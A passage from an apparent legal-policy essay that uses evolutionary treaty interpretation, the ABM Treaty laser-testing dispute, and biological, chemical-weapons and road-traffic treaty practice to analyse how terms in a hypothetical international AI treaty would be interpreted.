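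The doctrine would be a poor model for an AI treaty between rivals. A human rights treaty protects individuals, and a state loses no military advantage when a court orders it to stop birching teenagers. Under an AI treaty, each government restrains its own companies in return for the others doing the same, so a new interpretation could harm one government far more than the rest. European states have also accepted a court that decides what present-day conditions require. Without such a court, each government would decide for itself what the treaty now means.

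### Is presumed intention a fiction?

Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, argues that evolutionary interpretation is part of ordinary treaty interpretation, because every interpreter looks for the common intention of the parties. The interpreter establishes this "objectivized" intention from the text, context, purpose and other evidence that the Vienna rules allow, not from what the negotiators privately thought. Sometimes the evidence shows that the parties intended a term to evolve. Bjorge points out that the ICJ stressed the parties' intentions in *Namibia*, the Aegean case and the river case.

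He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A congressman votes for a constitutional amendment on "equal protection" because he wants government to treat people equally in their fundamental interests. He does not think education is one of those interests, so he sees nothing wrong with segregated schools. If a court later concludes that education is a fundamental interest and strikes down segregation, it serves his abstract intention (the rule he meant to lay down) but defeats his concrete one (what he expected the rule to cover). Both descriptions of his intention are true, so the court cannot choose between them on historical evidence alone.

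Another scholar, George Letsas, applied this distinction to the European Convention, and Bjorge follows both writers in assuming that the abstract intention should prevail.

That assumption is plausible for human rights but much less so for arms control. A government that signs a human rights treaty may well care more about protecting freedom than about its own list of freedoms. But one that limits its AI companies may care most about the details, because they determine what it gives up. It might share the abstract aim of preventing catastrophe and still refuse any treaty that did more than ban AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

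Critics usually complain that courts invent presumed intention. In *Namibia*, the court said that the parties must be "deemed" to have accepted evolving concepts, and in the river case Skotnikov found no evidence that anyone had wanted "comercio" to evolve. Bjorge himself concedes that his working definition of the parties' intention, the result of applying the Vienna rules correctly, comes close to assuming what he has to explain. If the intention is whatever correct interpretation produces, it cannot help to show which interpretation is correct.

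The complaint describes the 1858 treaty well, but it also applies to giving "comercio" a fixed meaning. Nothing in the judgment shows that the negotiators wanted that either. When the record doesn't show what the parties intended, an interpreter needs a default, and whichever one they use, they may be attributing to the parties a choice the parties never made.

The presumption is also less of a fiction for a treaty negotiated after 2009. Competent legal advisers now know that a court may let the meaning of a generic term in a long-lasting treaty evolve. If they leave such a term undefined and don't tie it to the date of signature, their government has accepted a known risk. This is evidence of a real choice, but it isn't conclusive, because the same advisers know about the Morocco case and negotiators sometimes leave a term vague when they can't agree whether it should evolve.

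### Testing the AI terms

The duration condition depends on how long the parties meant the treaty to last. If the invented treaty has no end date, it can meet the condition even though it was signed less than two years ago. A treaty that expired after three years would probably fail. This is an odd result for AI, which can change more in three years than the meaning of "comercio" did in a century, but the court based its rule on treaties whose words changed meaning slowly.

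"Dangerous capability" is generic in the court's sense because it refers to a class of abilities. The drafters also knew that models would gain new abilities, so the phrase is a strong candidate for the presumption.

It is less clear what the phrase would evolve into. In the Aegean case, "territorial status" followed general international law, which judges could look up. No comparable body of law defines which AI capabilities are dangerous. Much of the vocabulary comes from companies, which have an interest in how people use it. If a leading developer started calling a capability "dangerous" only when no safeguard could contain it, and others copied the usage, an evolving term might take on a meaning that no government had chosen. An interpreter should give such usage little weight until regulators and legislatures in the treaty's member states have adopted it.

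The invented treaty does not use the term "frontier model", but a real one might. The term satisfies the presumption even more easily, because it compares a model with others of its time. A treaty that required outside testing of "frontier models" would cover each new leader without any change of meaning, but it would also stop covering the old ones. GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol within months, but that did not make Sol any safer. If the drafters meant to regulate models because they are dangerous, a term that covers only the leaders will drop some models too early. Where the treaty defines a frontier model by a number, as California's Senate Bill 53 does, the definition replaces the ordinary meaning, and the term no longer changes as the field advances.

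"10^24 FLOP" fails the first condition because it is a quantity, not a class of things, and a floating-point operation will be the same in 2035 as in 2025. The number resembles the boundary terms in Guillaume's list because it is meant to mark a line that every party can find.

The other words in Clause A can still evolve in meaning. "Training run" refers to a class of activity, as "comercio" does. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP adjusting a model's parameters and another 7 × 10^23 having the model generate practice answers to learn from. If people in January 2025 counted only the first figure as training, the run is within the limit by that usage. If accepted usage later includes both, the total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the run is illegal, even though the number in the clause is the same. The developer could reasonably complain that it had no warning.

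### The three questions

Under this reading, Clause B covers autonomous cyberattack. The simplest argument, which follows the pollution opinion, applies the existing meaning of "dangerous capability" to new facts. The phrase means a capability that could cause severe harm, and testers have since shown that models can break into simulated networks by themselves. If a government insists that in January 2025 the phrase referred only to weapons of mass destruction, the presumption provides a second argument, because the phrase is generic and the treaty has no end date.

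An objecting government would need more than a negotiating record that doesn't mention cyberattack. If the record showed that the negotiators had considered cyberattack and agreed to leave it out, the reasoning in *Johnston* and the words "as a general rule" in the 2009 judgment would both support the objection.

An evolving meaning could weaken the treaty when dangerous models are already freely available. If experts and regulators came to judge a model only by the danger it adds to what people can already download, "dangerous" might take on that meaning. A company could then lawfully deploy a second model that helps with biological weapons because the first can already be downloaded. The Aegean case shows that courts can let terms evolve towards weaker obligations as well as stricter ones.

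However, the government that wants the deployment has not yet made its case. Testers commonly measure added danger, but that practice does not give the word a settled meaning. The government's reading would also let a single leak or free release anywhere in the world remove a capability from Clause B for every company. The ICJ rejected Costa Rica's widest reading of "comercio" because it left a limiting phrase with almost no effect, and an interpreter could reject this reading for the same reason. For now, the better reading is that the second model remains banned, though that could change if the parties' own laws adopted the narrower meaning.

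The run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP remains lawful, provided the company has counted everything that "training run" now includes. A government could cite the Iron Rhine award to argue that the limit should adapt to keep its original effect. Slovakia made a similar argument after its joint dam project with Hungary could not go ahead as planned. It dammed the Danube on its own territory and defended this as an "approximate application" of their treaty. The ICJ rejected this defence, and Binder agrees, because the doctrine has no clear criteria for how close an approximation must be. An "equivalent" of 10^24 FLOP has the same weakness. After two years, a limit with the same effect would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency grew threefold a year, and about 2.8 × 10^22 if it grew sixfold. A rival's run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be legal only under the first of these limits.

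## Can original intent be found for unforeseen technology? The missile defence treaty dispute

Original intent and evolutionary interpretation both start from what the drafters intended, so neither helps much if the drafters had no intention about a technology they could not describe. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In 1985 they disagreed about whether it banned tests of laser weapons in space.

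### What the negotiators wrote about weapons nobody had built

Each superpower wanted to be sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack, and a missile defence covering the other's whole country would have put that in doubt. Both therefore gave up nationwide defences. Each could protect two small areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles per area.

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (text from the Federation of American Scientists) defines an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", then adds "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V, each side promises not to "develop, test, or deploy" sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems or components.

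The negotiators knew that other kinds of defence might follow. On the day of the signing, the heads of the two delegations initialled agreed statements, which FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) reproduces. Agreed Statement D covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", whose components could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such a system, the parties would discuss specific limits on it and agree on them by amending the treaty.

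In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the research programme that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A laser can destroy a missile without an interceptor, and a sensor in orbit can partly replace a radar by tracking a missile's heat. Article II lists neither device, and SDI's planners wanted to put both in space, where Article V forbids testing. The legality of this plan depended on whether Article V covered devices that the negotiators had mentioned only as "other physical principles".

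### The broad and narrow readings

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts and ruled out only their deployment. Until then, American officials had told Congress and their allies the opposite. A few days later, in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1985), McFarlane told Reagan that the new interpretation "came to light" while officials were examining the treaty and its negotiating record to find the boundaries of the research programme. They already had a programme that would benefit from the interpretation when they found it.

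The legal argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. People called his interpretation the broad reading because it gave the two governments more freedom to test, even though it made the ban cover less. They called the traditional interpretation the narrow reading.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Permits development and testing at agreed ranges, but no deployment until the parties agree on limits | Permits development and testing, but no deployment until the parties agree on limits |
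| Laser in space | Bans development, testing and deployment | Permits development and testing, but no deployment until the parties agree on limits |
| Conventional interceptor missile in space | Bans development, testing and deployment | Bans development, testing and deployment |

Supporters of the broad reading took the list in Article II as a complete definition, so they held that a laser was not an "ABM system" under Article V and that only Statement D applied to it. Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also argued that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. Their argument appears in the Congressional Record for May 1987, a copy of which is in CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, and it fits the general practice of trying to give every clause some effect.

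Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Chayes, a lawyer and former Air Force official, defended the narrow reading in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. Under this reading, Article II defines an ABM system by its function, and the word "currently" shows that the components listed are examples from 1972. Article V then covers anything in space that performs that function. Statement D is still needed because Article V does not cover lasers at fixed sites on land. The statement's opening words also support the narrow reading, because the parties agreed to discuss limits on new systems "in order to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems. That purpose makes little sense unless the obligation already extended to new systems.

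The narrow reading fits the text better, since the broad one makes the word "currently" redundant. But Statement D mentions only deployment, and a careful drafter who wanted to keep new technology out of space altogether could have mentioned testing too.

Both sides agreed that the treaty still meant what its drafters had intended in 1972, but they disagreed about what that was. Evolutionary interpretation would not have avoided the argument. "ABM system" is a generic term and Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration, so under the presumption that the ICJ adopted in 2009, Article V would probably extend to lasers in space. Sofaer's supporters could have replied that the drafters had thought about new technology and chosen to negotiate over it. That choice is good evidence that they did not want the old terms to expand automatically.

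### The evidence of what the two sides had agreed

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and was now advising Reagan on arms control, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. His secret *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* called the legal issue "ambiguous". According to Nitze, the negotiating record showed that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted the limit on deployment in Statement D.

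Sofaer concluded from this history that the Soviets had never agreed to ban the testing of new systems in space, so the ban could not bind the United States either. His legal point was fair, because only a shared intention counts. But the Soviets could have resisted the ban during the negotiation and still accepted it by the end. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the same record and concluded in 1987 that the American negotiators had obtained Soviet agreement to the traditional interpretation.

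The record was hard to use. Biden and Ritch's *The Treaty Power* describes it as hundreds of pages of classified American memoranda, which interested senators could read in a special room in the Capitol. In March 1987, seventeen months after the administration had announced the broad reading on the strength of this record, Sofaer testified that documents were "continuing to turn up out of the boxes". Joseph Biden, then a senator, led the opposition to Sofaer, and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, so their account is hostile. Sofaer's own top-secret *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, of February 1987, gives it some support. It told the White House that the work needed for a final decision was "substantially advanced, but still incomplete".

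A senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Sofaer and Nunn each believed the secret record supported his own position, and that resorting to it had "resolved nothing". In any case, the Vienna rules rank preparatory work below the text and later practice, and memoranda that one government wrote for itself are weak evidence of what the other accepted.

Nunn relied heavily on a different record, the Senate's 1972 proceedings on the treaty. Sofaer at first claimed that these supported him. After Nunn and Senator Carl Levin challenged the claim, he withdrew it and blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. In his May 1987 study, Sofaer conceded that some Nixon administration officials had implied the narrow reading to the Senate, but still called the broad one "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of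 ABM Treaty*.

Officials' statements to the Senate are good evidence of what the Senate agreed to, but weaker evidence of what the Soviet Union agreed to, because one government cannot bind another by explaining a treaty to its own legislature. The statements were public, however, so Moscow could have objected if it thought they described a stricter treaty than the one it had signed.

Later conduct also favoured the narrow reading. The Los Angeles Times noted that both governments had kept to it for fifteen years. But for most of that time neither had been ready to test a laser weapon in space, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they read the treaty. Government statements from those years are better evidence. For example, the arms control reports that Reagan's own administration sent to Congress before 1985 described the treaty in the traditional, narrow way.

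The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading at once. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, called it a "deliberate deceit" in Pravda on 19 October 1985. If Nitze's account of the negotiations is right, the two governments had reversed their positions since 1972, when the Americans wanted to restrict future technology and the Soviets resisted. By 1985 the Americans expected to lead in that technology, and the Soviets were holding them to the restriction. An interpreter should therefore give most weight to what governments said before they knew which reading would help them.

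### The costs of a convenient reading

Nitze warned McFarlane that the new approach could damage the American claim that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets relied on Agreed Statement F, which allows such radars for tracking objects in space. To answer them, the Americans had to read Statement F in light of the whole treaty, so they could hardly read Statement D by its words alone.

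The broad reading was also less useful than its supporters had hoped. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued in February 1987 that it would make research faster and cheaper, for example by allowing tests of sensors in aircraft and in orbit. But much of the early SDI plan relied on kinetic kill vehicles, which destroy a missile by colliding with it. Sofaer advised that many tests of these vehicles would be lawful under the broad reading only if the vehicles were not "missiles". He also pointed out that the treaty never defined a "component" based on other physical principles.

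Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had pressed Reagan to restructure the programme around the broad reading, faced the same difficulty. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to the President's Assistant*, he asked whether kinetic weapons in space used "other physical principles" at all. If not, both readings banned testing them there. In December 1987 the National Security Council staff ordered Sofaer to give an opinion within six weeks. After two years of argument about whether the clause on unforeseen technology allowed testing, the administration still did not know which technologies the clause covered.

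Congress prevented the administration from acting on the broad reading. An amendment by Levin and Nunn to the 1987 defence bill blocked any SDI test that only this reading would permit. Reagan had kept the programme within the narrow reading from the start. A White House text held by the Reagan Library (2025) describes the broad reading as "fully justified" but explains that the programme was structured to fit the narrower one.

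### The Senate's condition of 1988

Once Sofaer could no longer say that the 1972 proceedings supported him, he needed a reason to disregard them. The administration argued that an interpretation of a treaty that officials had given the Senate bound later presidents only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it when consenting to the treaty. Opponents called this the Sofaer Doctrine.

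Biden and Ritch point out that a president could almost always escape such a test. Senators seldom debate treaty terms that everybody understands the same way, so they leave little proof that they intended or relied on those terms. The doctrine would therefore have made those terms the easiest to reinterpret.

The Senate responded when it considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. In May 1988 it consented to ratification on the condition that the United States interpret that treaty according to the "common understanding" the President and the Senate shared at the time. This understanding is based first on the text and then on what the executive's representatives formally told the Senate the text meant. The United States may not "agree to or adopt" a different interpretation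 unless the Senate consents to a further treaty or protocol, or Congress enacts a new statute.

Because the condition includes the words "agree to", it also matters for the current-parties reading. The Foreign Relations Committee considered a case in which Reagan's successor and Gorbachev both wanted to give the INF Treaty a new meaning. International law would not prevent this, since all the parties would have agreed, but the condition would require the President to go back to Congress first. The condition formally covered only the INF Treaty, but the Senate based it on the Constitution so that its principle would apply to every treaty.

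The condition did not bind the Soviet Union, so a treaty could mean different things in Washington and abroad. Sofaer's side warned that the United States might then face tighter limits than its rival. Biden and Ritch reply that nobody could name a real example and that the Soviet Union accepted the ABM Treaty as the Senate had understood it in 1972. Their reply works well for that treaty but would be less reassuring for an AI treaty if several governments had explained "dangerous capabilities" differently to their parliaments.

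Senator Nunn also threatened to ask for the complete INF negotiating record unless the administration dropped its doctrine, and the Senate later demanded all of it. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), critics thought the treaty might leave the Soviets free to produce a key element of their SS-20 missile. The negotiators flew back to Geneva and settled the point in a marathon session with "puzzled but intensely irritated" Soviet officials. The negotiation was tiresome, but both governments still wanted the treaty, and neither yet had a weapon that depended on the answer.

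### Back to negotiation

Under either reading, Statement D required the two governments to talk before anyone deployed a laser defence. The dispute was about testing, so those talks could not sensibly wait until deployment. Nitze later advised Secretary of State George Shultz that the United States would have to agree with the Soviets on what the treaty permitted for systems based on other physical principles. In April 1987 Gorbachev suggested that the two sides agree on a list of devices that neither could put into space. FAS preferred capability thresholds to bans on whole categories, so that the treaty's limits would apply to any device above a certain level of performance.

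In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading. It told the Senate that the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of mobile and space-based systems whatever technology they used. Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's role in the treaty, accepted that reading too. From then on, an interpreter could rely on the two governments' shared position without reconstructing the negotiations of 1972.

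Article VI also forbade the parties to give missiles other than ABM interceptors "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not specify how fast or how far a missile had to fly to count as strategic. By then the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and a good enough defence against these might also stop some longer-range ones.

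On 26 September 1997, after about four years of talks, the parties agreed that a defence with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second was outside the treaty's limits as long as nobody tested it against a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. They kept the same limits on test targets for faster interceptors but could not agree that every such system complied with the treaty. They also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles, along with space-based substitutes that relied on other physical principles.

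The agreements turned a vague word into conditions that both sides could measure, and AI negotiators could do something similar for "dangerous". But such a clarification may need further approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) treats the agreements as amendments that required the Senate's consent. President Clinton never submitted them, so they never entered into force.

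In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. His administration wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and it did not argue that the 1972 text allowed them.

### What would count as evidence in an AI negotiation

The drafters of the ABM Treaty meant to prevent either side from deploying new kinds of defence without a further agreement, even though they could not describe the technology. It is less certain whether they shared an intention about testing such systems in space. The text suggests that they did, but their intention was not clear enough to stop a government with a strong reason to deny it.

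The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so the dispute over it is a poor guide to a treaty with many. In 1972 an American question and a Soviet answer were enough to create a common understanding. Among forty delegations, most would stay silent on most points, and anyone interpreting the treaty would have to decide which silences meant agreement. The Soviet Union opposed the broad reading as the only other party, so the case cannot show how much one government's objection would matter if thirty-eight others disagreed with it. The break-up of the Soviet Union hints at the added difficulty, because the 1997 package had to establish who the parties were. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed it alongside the United States and Russia.

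The negotiators of 1972 left a good model for recording intentions by separating statements agreed by both sides, understandings reached through questions and answers, and statements made by one side alone. In May 1971, for example, the Americans said that a ban on mobile systems would rule out launchers and radars that were not permanent, fixed types. In January 1972 they asked whether the Soviets agreed, and on 13 April the Soviet delegation confirmed "a general common understanding". Their record contains no such exchange about whether Article V covered lasers. It lists the American explanation of "tested in an ABM mode" as a unilateral statement, and the parties were still negotiating in 1997 over which tests that phrase covered.

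Negotiators of the invented AI treaty could ask a similar question about Clause A. The clause counts floating-point operations because developers use them to train today's large models. A company might one day train a model mainly with integer arithmetic, or on chips that compute with light, and perform far fewer than 10^24 FLOP. One government would say that the drafters meant to limit computation and used FLOP as the unit current at the time, while another would say that the limit covers only FLOP because the drafters chose that unit. The 2023 American executive order on AI avoided part of this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations". If the treaty counts only floating-point operations, a delegation can ask before the signing whether the limit covers other kinds of arithmetic and how to convert them to FLOP.

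The negotiators of Clause B could usefully ask whether "dangerous capabilities" includes cyberattack, but the answer would settle only that example. They should also ask whether the clause covers any capability that could cause severe harm, even if no model has it yet and nobody at the table has mentioned it. They should ask separately about training, internal use and release, because the ABM negotiators did not mention testing in Statement D, which let Sofaer argue that the treaty allowed it.

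Each government would have to answer in a document that all of them initial. They would give this document to their legislatures before any vote and to every state that later wants to join. If a government refused to answer, the record would be incomplete but still useful, because the others would learn before ratifying that they had no shared intention on that point.

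## Can the present parties agree in time? Biological, chemical and road traffic treaties

Negotiators can only ask about what they think of before signing. When something new comes up later, governments that rely on the present parties to agree on how the treaty applies need that agreement before the technology changes again. The parties to the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and road traffic have all had to decide whether existing terms cover new developments, and the dates show how long they took.

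### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, when their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government may not keep a tonne of it. Lawyers call this test a general purpose criterion. Because the convention has no list of banned germs, the same test applies to any germ engineered in the future.

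Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention called for a review conference five years after the treaty entered into force and required it to take account of new science. The article is reproduced in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The parties have continued to hold these conferences about every five years. *Background documents*, from VERTIC, a British organisation that specialises in treaty verification, lists eight between 1980 and 2016. At several of them, the parties declared that Article I covered the latest science.

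| Review conference | What the parties declared |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I had been broad enough to cover recent developments |
| 1986 | Article I applies to all developments in fields such as microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology |
| 1996 | The same, with molecular biology and "any applications resulting from genome studies" added |
| 2016 | Article I covers every relevant advance, whether it comes from biology or from "other fields of science" |

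The 1996 wording comes from that conference's *Final Document*. UNODA's *Science and technology* quotes the 2016 wording, which already appeared in a committee paper of the BWC Seventh Review Conference in 2011. "Other fields of science" could well include AI. But Article I would ban the pathogen somebody designed with a model's help, not the model itself.

These declarations are good examples of subsequent agreement, because the parties adopted them by consensus and stated what a particular article covers. They came late, since biologists first moved genes between organisms in the early 1970s and the parties did not name genetic engineering until 1986. But a weapon made with spliced genes had no peaceful justification in 1975 either, so the parties were confirming a meaning the text already had, and the delay did no legal harm.

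That also made the declarations easy to agree to, because no government had to give anything up and the conferences did not have to decide whether a particular programme was peaceful. The Soviet Union joined the consensus in 1986 while it was running a large secret biological weapons programme, and the treaty has no inspectors who could have found it.

The parties have been slower when they wanted more than a general statement. Their review in 2001 and 2002 produced no final declaration, so ten years passed between the declarations of 1996 and 2006. The BWC Ninth Review Conference (2022), which the parties had agreed to hold by 2021, finished in December 2022. It decided to develop a mechanism to assess new science and advise the parties, and left the details to a working group. According to CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons affairs, the group's remit also included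 verification, which has divided the parties for decades. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows that the group was still working on its recommendations in October 2025, almost three years after the conference.

If Clause B of the invented treaty used a purpose test, the free availability of similar models would not matter, because a model that helps to make a biological weapon has the same purpose however many others people can download. The test would be harder to apply to cyberattack. A tonne of anthrax is difficult to explain away, but a developer can nearly always say that a model finds weaknesses in software so that the software's owners can repair them. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nothing about it corresponds to the quantity of a germ. Governments would probably argue about who may use the model and with what safeguards.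 A purpose-based Clause B would rarely go out of date, but the parties would still have to agree on how it applied to each important model.

### Novichok and the control lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines its ban by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. An annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine much of what governments have to declare and what inspectors may check.

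On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a group that Soviet chemists had developed. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed a woman. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. The attack was illegal under the purpose test, which applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule. But the routine controls did not apply, because Novichok agents weren't on any schedule.

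The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. Article XV of the Convention has a short procedure for technical changes of this kind. If the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change goes through. The Council recommended this one on 14 January 2019. Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break" it, in the words of Canada's ambassador, whom The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons agency agrees to ban Soviet era nerve agents* quotes. According to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), one party then objected, which sent the proposal to the annual conference of all the parties. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which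 administers the treaty.)

Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal on 29 November 2018, and a party objected to the Council's handling of that one too. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reports that Russia then consulted the three Western governments and submitted a modified text on 24 September 2019. It included a group of chemicals that the Western proposal did not mention, from another toxic class called carbamates. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Each side got its own chemicals onto the schedule, which may have made it easier for each to accept the other's.

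The changes applied to every party 180 days after formal notification, and no government had to ratify them, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). They took effect in June 2020. The parties had adopted them about 21 months after the attack and thirteen months after the first proposal. Without the objection, they could have done so in April 2019. Russia, which Britain held responsible for the attack, was able to slow the process but did not stop it.

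This is the fastest contested change in the three regimes, and it happened under unusually good conditions. Chemists could identify the substances by their structure, nobody was defending the use of nerve agents, and the governments had just seen a murder attempt in an English city. They had not acted sooner, although a Russian chemist had disclosed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) reported that this change was the member states' first update to the list.

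It was also a change to the text. Parties cannot add a missing chemical to a list by interpreting the list, and they could not easily read 10^24 FLOP as a different number. The case therefore supports a quick procedure for amending lists and numbers more than it supports reading old terms in a new way.

### A divided vote on "law enforcement"

The parties tried reinterpretation in another dispute, over the Convention's exemption for toxic chemicals used for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died, according to the American count reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The United States also worried that some governments were using the exemption to hide work on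 weapons.

On 1 December 2021, the conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The treaty's Scientific Advisory Board had found that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin in aerosol form, because they spread unevenly and people react differently to the same dose. The OPCW gave the example of fentanyl, an opioid that doctors consider safe under controlled conditions.

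The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Russia, China and Iran were among the 10 against, and India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa abstained.

Russia's ambassador had set out the main objections in March, when the Council considered the text, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Shulgin, 2021). He asked whether anyone could say which chemicals the text covered, or even roughly how many. He also argued that the "understanding" would require governments to change their national laws, so it created new obligations and belonged in the amendment procedure. That procedure would have suited Russia, because an ordinary amendment fails if one party votes against it.

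His complaint about vagueness is fair, but the Convention's own definition of a toxic chemical is just as vague. Supporters could also point out that the Convention already allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement only in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. A gas that is likely to kill many of the people the police are trying to rescue arguably fails that test already.

The decision was valid under the Convention's voting rule, which requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions don't count, and 85 of the 95 votes cast were in favour. It is less clear that such a vote counts as the parties' agreement. For a subsequent agreement, the International Law Commission requires agreement in substance between the parties, but only 44% of the Convention's 193 parties at the time had voted in favour, and ten had voted against. The abstentions are weak evidence of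 agreement too. The State of Palestine (2021) said it abstained because the decision "did not reflect any common understanding among States Parties".

A treaty can give a majority the power to settle its meaning for everyone, as the WTO's members did. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its conference a broad power to take decisions on any question about the treaty that the Council brings to it, but does not clearly let the conference impose an interpretation on parties that reject it. Even the decision's supporters disagreed about its effect. The State Department said that the vote had effectively ended the exemption, while South Korea's delegate, who had voted in favour, said that the decision "does not create any obligations for States Parties", as quoted in *OPCW*, Quinn's (2021) summary of the conference.

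The vote is better treated as a supplementary means of interpretation, like the resolutions that Japan had not supported in the whaling case. An interpreter could use it to confirm a reading of the text but should not treat it as binding on Russia. It matters more for the 85 states that voted in favour, because any of them that used such a gas would have to explain its own vote. In a larger version of the invented treaty, a majority could likewise declare that Clause B covers cyberattack, but this would have the same limited effect on any state that voted against.

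The conference noted that its understanding was "based upon the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked the scientists to keep reviewing the subject. This part of the text is worth copying because a later interpreter can see what evidence the understanding rested on, and a government can ask to reopen it when the evidence changes.

### Does every car need a driver?

The 1949 and 1968 Conventions on Road Traffic both require every vehicle on the road to have a driver, who must at all times be able to control it. When governments negotiated these rules nobody was building a car that could drive itself through traffic. Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, identifies three readings that emerged as automated driving developed:

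- Only a person who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated cars break the rule.
- A person who sets the destination or tells the car to stop is also a driver, so every automated car can comply.
- The conventions never contemplated automated driving, so the requirement does not apply to it.

Supporters of any of the three readings could claim to respect what the drafters meant. The first reading keeps to the activity the drafters knew, the second stretches the word, and the third leaves parties free where the drafters were silent. Smith finds that the first tended to appeal to civil-law countries that had joined the 1968 convention and copied its rules into national law. Common-law countries in the older convention were more inclined to the other two. He also notes that governments became interested in a reading when it fitted a solution they thought they could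 get.

The parties discuss such questions in the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), which has had automated driving on its agenda since about 2001. They first settled an easier part of the problem, driver assistance systems. A 2016 amendment to the 1968 convention listed conditions under which these systems "shall be deemed to be in conformity with" the duty to control the car.

In 2018 the forum adopted by consensus a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. It recommended, for example, that an automated system should obey traffic rules. Governments that thought automated cars were already legal took its adoption as support for their view. Others had joined the consensus because they saw the resolution as a first step towards an amendment. The consensus therefore did not show that governments agreed on what "driver" means, though an interpreter who saw only the record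 of the adoption could easily think it did.

Amending one convention could also create a problem under the other. When Smith wrote, 52 states belonged only to the 1949 convention, 34 only to the 1968 one, and 47 to both. Governments widely regard the 1949 convention as impossible to amend, because two-thirds of its parties would have to accept a change and they have never adopted one. If the parties to the 1968 convention amended it to allow automated driving, somebody could argue that the nearly identical words in the 1949 convention must still forbid it.

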